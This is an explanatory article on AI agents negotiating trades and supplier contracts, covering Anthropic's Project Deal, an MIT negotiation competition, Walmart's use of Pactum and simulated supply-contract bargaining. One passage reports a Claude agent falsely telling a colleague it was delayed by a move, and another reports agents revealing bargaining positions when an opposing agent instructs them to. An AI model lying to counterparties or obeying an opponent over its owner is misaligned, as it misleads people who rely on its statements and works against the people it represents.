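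Anthropic also asked the volunteers to rank the goods and prices they had ended up with in each market. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 ranked their Opus results higher and 11 ranked their Haiku results higher. A split this uneven could easily arise by chance, and at least 20 people would have had to prefer Opus for the result to meet the usual 5% standard. Any preference was too weak to detect in so small a group, so the ranking doesn't show that people were indifferent between the two models.

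Anthropic concludes that people with the weaker model got worse deals and didn't seem to notice. They probably missed it partly because each person lost little. In the real market, the average volunteer took part in about five deals, so losing around $2.50 on each would have come to less than $15. A volunteer could reasonably care more about getting the right item than about that amount. A weak agent would be even harder to detect in everyday use, because an ordinary customer sees only one set of results, while the volunteers could compare four.

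A company that judges its agents by customer satisfaction could therefore keep one that regularly overpays by about 12% ($2.45 on the average price of $20.05). To find the problem, it would have to let different agents negotiate over the same items, as Anthropic did, or compare its prices with those that others paid.

Satisfaction is more useful for detecting purchases that don't suit the owner. In the real market, where every agent used the stronger model, one volunteer's agent bought him a snowboard identical to the one he already owned. The agent had predicted his taste very well, but a second snowboard is worth much less to someone who already has one. A price check would have missed this mistake, but the owner would have noticed it immediately if the agent had asked him.

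Another Claude agent, arranging for its owner to spend a day with a colleague's dog, falsely said that it had been delayed by moving into a new home. This was harmless among colleagues, but a supplier might rely on a false statement about a delivery date or a rival's offer. Revilla and Saenz (2025) point out in *How AI Is Reshaping Supplier Negotiations* that the company is responsible for its AI tool's mistakes.

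The experiment did not test how such a market would work among strangers. The volunteers worked for the company that built the agents, knew one another and had little reason to cheat. Anthropic has a commercial interest in showing that its agents can trade, although it also published the less flattering finding about Haiku. In the survey, 46% said they would pay for such a service, but their answers did not commit them to paying.

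### The person who writes the instructions

Some volunteers asked their agents to bargain hard and others wanted to seem nice to their colleagues, but these requests made no clear difference. Sellers who wanted aggressive bargaining received about $6 more per item, but their asking prices were also about $26 higher on average, which explained nearly all of the gap.

The instructions mattered much more in the experiment that Imas, Lee and Misra report in *Agentic Interactions*. Participants wrote instructions for an AI agent that would negotiate over a used Toyota, once as buyer and once as seller. Without a deal, the seller could trade the car in for $18,000 and the buyer could get one from a dealer for $22,000, so the two sides had $4,000 to share. At $19,500, for example, the seller gained $1,500 and the buyer $2,500. Participants earned larger bonuses when their agents gained more, and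 they could test their instructions in simulations as often as they liked.

Results varied at least as much as when people negotiated in person. Everyone had the same goal, so if the agents had been equally good at pursuing it, only randomness in the language model's output would have made the results vary. The writers' characteristics explained about 17% of the variation, and a numerical summary of the text they wrote explained about 63%. Better models made little difference.

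The agents had no information about the people who wrote their instructions, so traits such as personality could affect the results only through those instructions. *Agentic Interactions* (2026) calls the ability to instruct an agent to pursue one's goals "machine fluency" and suggests that it could become a new source of inequality. A person who bargains well face to face may write poor instructions. Some of the links between personal traits and results were the reverse of those in human bargaining.

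Anthropic acknowledges that its finding somewhat conflicts with this one. The experiments collected instructions differently, which may explain the conflict. Participants in Imas and colleagues' experiment wrote whole strategies themselves, whereas Claude interviewed Anthropic's volunteers and Anthropic put their answers into a common form. An interview may protect people who would write poor instructions on their own, though neither experiment tested this. Anthropic also looked only at whether people had asked for aggressive bargaining, which is a small part of what instructions can contain.

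### What a friendly tone gains and costs

*Advancing AI Negotiations* (Vaccaro, Caoson and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) that tested a much wider range of instructions, written by 253 people recruited from more than 50 countries. Every agent used the small language model GPT-4o-mini and negotiated with every other agent over a rental contract, a job offer and the price of a chair. The rental and job negotiations involved several issues, so both sides could gain by giving way on whatever mattered less to them. The first analysis covered about 120,000 negotiations. The version published in 2026 covers more than 180,000, according to Walsh's *The surprising power of warmth in AI negotiations*.

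The organisers scored each agent on how much it gained for itself, how much both sides gained together, how quickly it reached a deal and what impression it left on the other side. They measured the impression by having the opposing agent answer a questionnaire that psychologists designed for human negotiators. An AI agent has no working relationship to protect, so its answers might mean little. The organisers therefore also had people negotiate with the agents and answer the same questions. The agents' and people's ratings had a correlation of 0.54, so either set accounts for about 29% of the variation in the other. This is enough to show broad tendencies, but a company couldn't use an AI's rating in place of a particular supplier's opinion.

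Agents with warmer instructions left better impressions and reached more deals. They also earned more points overall in negotiations over several issues. But among negotiations that ended in a deal, warm agents earned fewer points than cold ones, and agents with more dominant instructions claimed more. Warmth therefore helped mainly by preventing negotiations from ending without a deal.

How much a company loses from an impasse depends on what it can do instead. Suppose a cold agent makes deals in 60 of 100 negotiations and gains 50 points per deal, while a warm agent makes deals in 80 and gains 42 points per deal.

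| Value of the company's alternative when talks fail | Cold agent's total | Warm agent's total |
|---|---|---|
| 0 points | 3,000 | 3,360 |
| 30 points | 4,200 | 3,960 |

A company with no alternative should use the warm agent, while one with a good second supplier would earn more with the cold one. The other side's alternatives matter too. Jared Curhan, one of the organisers, told Walsh that warmth may matter less when one side's alternatives are so poor that it keeps negotiating even if the other treats it badly. A small supplier that depends on one large customer, for example, may accept a deal even if the customer treats it coldly, so counting deals would not show the damage to the relationship.

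The competition can't prove that warmth caused the better results, because participants wrote their own instructions and the warm ones may also have been better in other ways. Each negotiation was also a single encounter, so an agent had nothing to gain later from treating the other side well.

A company can choose an agent's tone in advance and expect the agent to keep it. *Personality engineering with AI agents* (2026) argues that agents can be both very warm and very dominant, which few people can sustain, and that a hostile conversation doesn't affect how they behave in the next one.

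The competition also showed that some AI agents, unlike people, will reveal their bargaining positions when an opponent instructs them to. One agent did very well at claiming value this way, but ranked in the bottom 12% for the impression it left. The overall winner prepared privately before making offers, working out its goals, its walk-away point and the other side's likely priorities. A company has to protect such information, and the safest way is to keep it from the negotiating agent. A separate program can hold the lowest acceptable price and approve or reject each offer.

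### How Walmart divides the work

Walmart has used software from a company called Pactum to negotiate with suppliers since at least 2021. It uses the software for the many suppliers whose contracts are too small to justify a negotiator's time, which procurement staff call the long tail. According to MIT Sloan Management Review's *Procurement in the Age of Automation*, major suppliers typically make up 20% of a company's suppliers but 80% of its procurement budget. The rest usually get standard terms that they can't negotiate.

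Before the chatbot contacted anyone, managers and buyers chose the suppliers and decided which trade-offs were acceptable. They might agree to pay earlier in return for a discount, give a supplier 60 days' written notice before ending the contract, or offer it the chance to sell more products. The tool in this 2023 account was deterministic, meaning the same inputs always produced the same offers, so it couldn't make a concession that nobody at Walmart had approved. Once the negotiation started, the buyer took no further part, while a person on the supplier's side considered the options and could make counteroffers.

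These trade-offs can benefit both sides. Suppose a supplier has a $100,000 invoice and borrows at 10% a year, while the retailer borrows at 5%. Paying 60 days sooner saves the supplier $1,644 and costs the retailer $822. If the supplier gives a discount of $1,200 in return, it gains $444 and the retailer gains $378. The retailer's managers can work this out once and tell the chatbot to accept any discount above 0.9% for payment 60 days sooner.

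The same calculation shows how a retailer can report a gain from a deal that leaves the two companies worse off overall. If the retailer pays 60 days later at the same price, it gains $822 and the supplier loses $1,644. Pactum's sales material, *Capture savings your team could never reach*, counts both kinds of deal as successes. It advertises early-payment discounts as well as a median of 30 extra days to pay where suppliers changed their terms.

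Most published savings figures come from Pactum. One of its founders told Fortune (2021) that large customers such as Walmart gained 2.8% to 6.8% in profitability from each supplier deal. Pactum later put Walmart's average savings at 3%, according to Fox Business' *Walmart using AI to negotiate cost, purchase terms with vendors*. MIT Sloan Management Review, whose writers studied procurement at dozens of organisations, gave a range of 7% to 10% in 2023. The figures cover different periods and perhaps different contracts, so they don't necessarily conflict. They are also hard to interpret without a comparison group. If the chatbot obtained 7% off while market prices fell by 4%, the buyer would have made most of that saving without it.

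Pactum says 63% of the suppliers its agents contact start a negotiation. The share that reach agreement can't be higher and is probably lower, since some talks fail.

Suppliers seem to like the chatbot. Fox Business, citing Bloomberg, reported that about 75% preferred it to a human negotiator, and in surveys cited by MIT Sloan Management Review, 83% liked being able to make counteroffers. This is a real improvement for suppliers that had never had a chance to negotiate. But Project Deal suggests that such answers are poor evidence of good terms, because suppliers don't know what a tougher negotiator would have obtained. Surveys of participants would also miss any suppliers who ignored the invitation because they disliked the idea. A teaching case on Pactum from the Thunderbird School of Global Management mentions difficulties in maintaining supplier relationships and personal contact.

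Walmart's first trial of automated negotiation involved small suppliers in one country. By 2023 the company had added mid-sized suppliers and more countries. Revilla and Saenz reported in 2025 that AI was negotiating replenishment terms for frequently purchased, low-margin items without human approval. In June 2026, MIT Sloan still named Walmart among the companies using AI agents for supplier deals at scale, and Pactum lists Walmart among its more than 50 corporate customers.

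At Walmart, buyers use their judgement mostly at the start. They must consider automating every negotiation, but they can handle a negotiation themselves if they record their reasons. At the shipping company Maersk, an expert approves the final agreement. Walmart's arrangement saves more time, but it works only if buyers can tell beforehand which suppliers need a human negotiator. Maersk's expert can respond to something that came up during the talks.

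### Where AI agents lost value in supply contracts

In Walmart's negotiations, a person represented the supplier, but suppliers can use agents too. In *When LLM Agents Negotiate*, Liang and Xu (2026) simulated 9,840 negotiations between a manufacturer and a shop, with language models representing both sides. They used nine models from OpenAI, Google and Alibaba. The shop knew whether demand would average 80 units or 40, while the manufacturer knew only that each was equally likely. The two sides had to agree on a quantity and a total payment within ten rounds of offers.

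Each unit cost $30 to make and sold for $60, and unsold units were worthless. If demand is high and varies as it did in the study, the best order is 80 units, which should bring in about $4,561 in sales and cost $2,400 to make. The table uses these figures to show how a deal can divide value or destroy it.

| Deal when demand is high | Shop's expected profit | Manufacturer's profit | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
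| 80 units for $3,480 | $1,081 | $1,080 | $2,161 |
| 80 units for $4,200 | $361 | $1,800 | $2,161 |
| 80 units for $4,700 | −$139 | $2,300 | $2,161 |
| 60 units for $2,700 | $895 | $900 | $1,795 |
| 80 units for $3,480, agreed in round three when each extra round costs 10% | $875 | $875 | $1,750 |

As with the chips, the payment only divides the gain, while the quantity and timing change its size. Liang and Xu compared the agents with an equilibrium, a pair of strategies in which each side responds as well as possible to the other and draws the right conclusions from the other's offers. The next table shows the results when each model negotiated with a copy of itself.

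| Negotiators | Reached agreement | Share of best total, ignoring delay | Average rounds | Deals that lost money for one side |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strongest model from each company | 100.0% | 98.9% | 3.25 | 0.0% |
| Middle models | 99.9% | 96.4% | 2.93 | 0.6% |
| Weakest models | 96.8% | 91.0% | 2.75 | 19.2% |
| Equilibrium | 100.0% | 100.0% | 1.25 | None |

The agents created most of the available value, and most of the shortfall came from poor terms in otherwise sensible deals. After losses from delay, they kept only 66% of the best possible total, compared with 96% in equilibrium. Liang and Xu treat the calculation with delay as a stress test, because software can exchange offers in seconds and a real company might lose nothing by waiting. Losses from delay become large if someone has to approve every offer. With a two-day wait for each approval, three rounds take six days. A company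 that wants a human check would do better to approve the limits beforehand or the finished deal.

The loss-making deals are a more serious problem, since the agents were instructed to reject them. In most of these deals, the shop agreed to pay more than it could expect to earn, and expected earnings are harder to calculate than the manufacturer's cost. GPT-4o-mini, the model behind every agent in the MIT competition, was involved in a loss-making deal 36% of the time, so the competition's findings may not apply to more capable models. Ordinary software can catch these errors without human judgement by calculating the expected profit from each deal and blocking any that would lose money.

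How the agents divided the value depended partly on which company had built them. When each model negotiated with its own copy, the shop received on average 40% of the total with OpenAI's models, 50% with Google's and 70% with Alibaba's. Alibaba's strongest model, Qwen3-Max, created nearly as much value as the other companies' strongest models when it negotiated with itself. When it played the manufacturer against those models, it kept only 27% of the total.

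In Liang and Xu's comparisons across companies, the more capable model didn't always get the better deal. This qualifies the lesson of Project Deal, which compared two models from a single company. Liang and Xu found the same pattern within OpenAI's range, where the more capable model did better. GPT-5.2 earned an average of $931 as the manufacturer against the smaller GPT-5-mini, which earned $680 when the roles were reversed. A business would therefore need to test an agent in the role it will play and against the kinds of agent it will meet.

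The instructions also set how patient each side should be. The shop received 71% of the total when it was the more patient side and 40% when the manufacturer was, compared with 91% and 13% in equilibrium. The agents divided the gains more evenly than purely self-interested negotiators would. A company may welcome this if it wants to keep its suppliers, but it should choose how to divide the gains itself rather than accept whatever split the model tends to produce.

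### Which terms a company can fix beforehand

Price, quantity, payment date and notice period are the easiest terms to leave to an agent, because managers can set a limit for each and state how much of one they would trade for another. For example, they can state the discount they would need for paying early, because the company can calculate what early payment costs it and use the same figure for most small suppliers.

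Managers have to set a limit for the whole programme as well as for individual deals, much as an agency placing refugees has to consider the whole list. If 500 suppliers each accept early payment on a $100,000 invoice, $50 million leaves the company's account two months sooner than planned, even though every deal is profitable. A person who approved the deals one at a time might not notice the total.

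A person should decide whether to accept a clause that nobody expected. For example, a supplier might offer 3% off if the retailer agrees not to buy a competing product for two years. If no manager has put a value on that restriction, the agent has no basis for accepting or refusing it, though a language model might still produce a persuasive reason to do either. The simplest safeguard is to give the agent a list of approved clauses and instruct it to stop and call a buyer when the supplier proposes anything else. If the same request keeps coming up, managers can decide what it is worth and add it to the list.

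Relationships are harder, because they can matter even when every term looks ordinary. Suppose pressing a supplier for 2% off a $50,000 contract would save $1,000, but losing that supplier would stop production for two weeks and cost $80,000. The pressure is worthwhile only if it raises the chance of losing the supplier by less than 1.25 percentage points. A buyer who knows that the owner is close to retirement may judge the risk to be higher. This private information is relevant to a prediction, and the company could record it and exclude the supplier from automated talks.

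The buyer may also think the company shouldn't press a supplier that kept delivering through a shortage, even if there is no risk of losing it. A manager would have to decide whether that loyalty is worth $1,000. The company could adopt a general rule to spare such suppliers, but someone would still have to decide which ones had earned that treatment.
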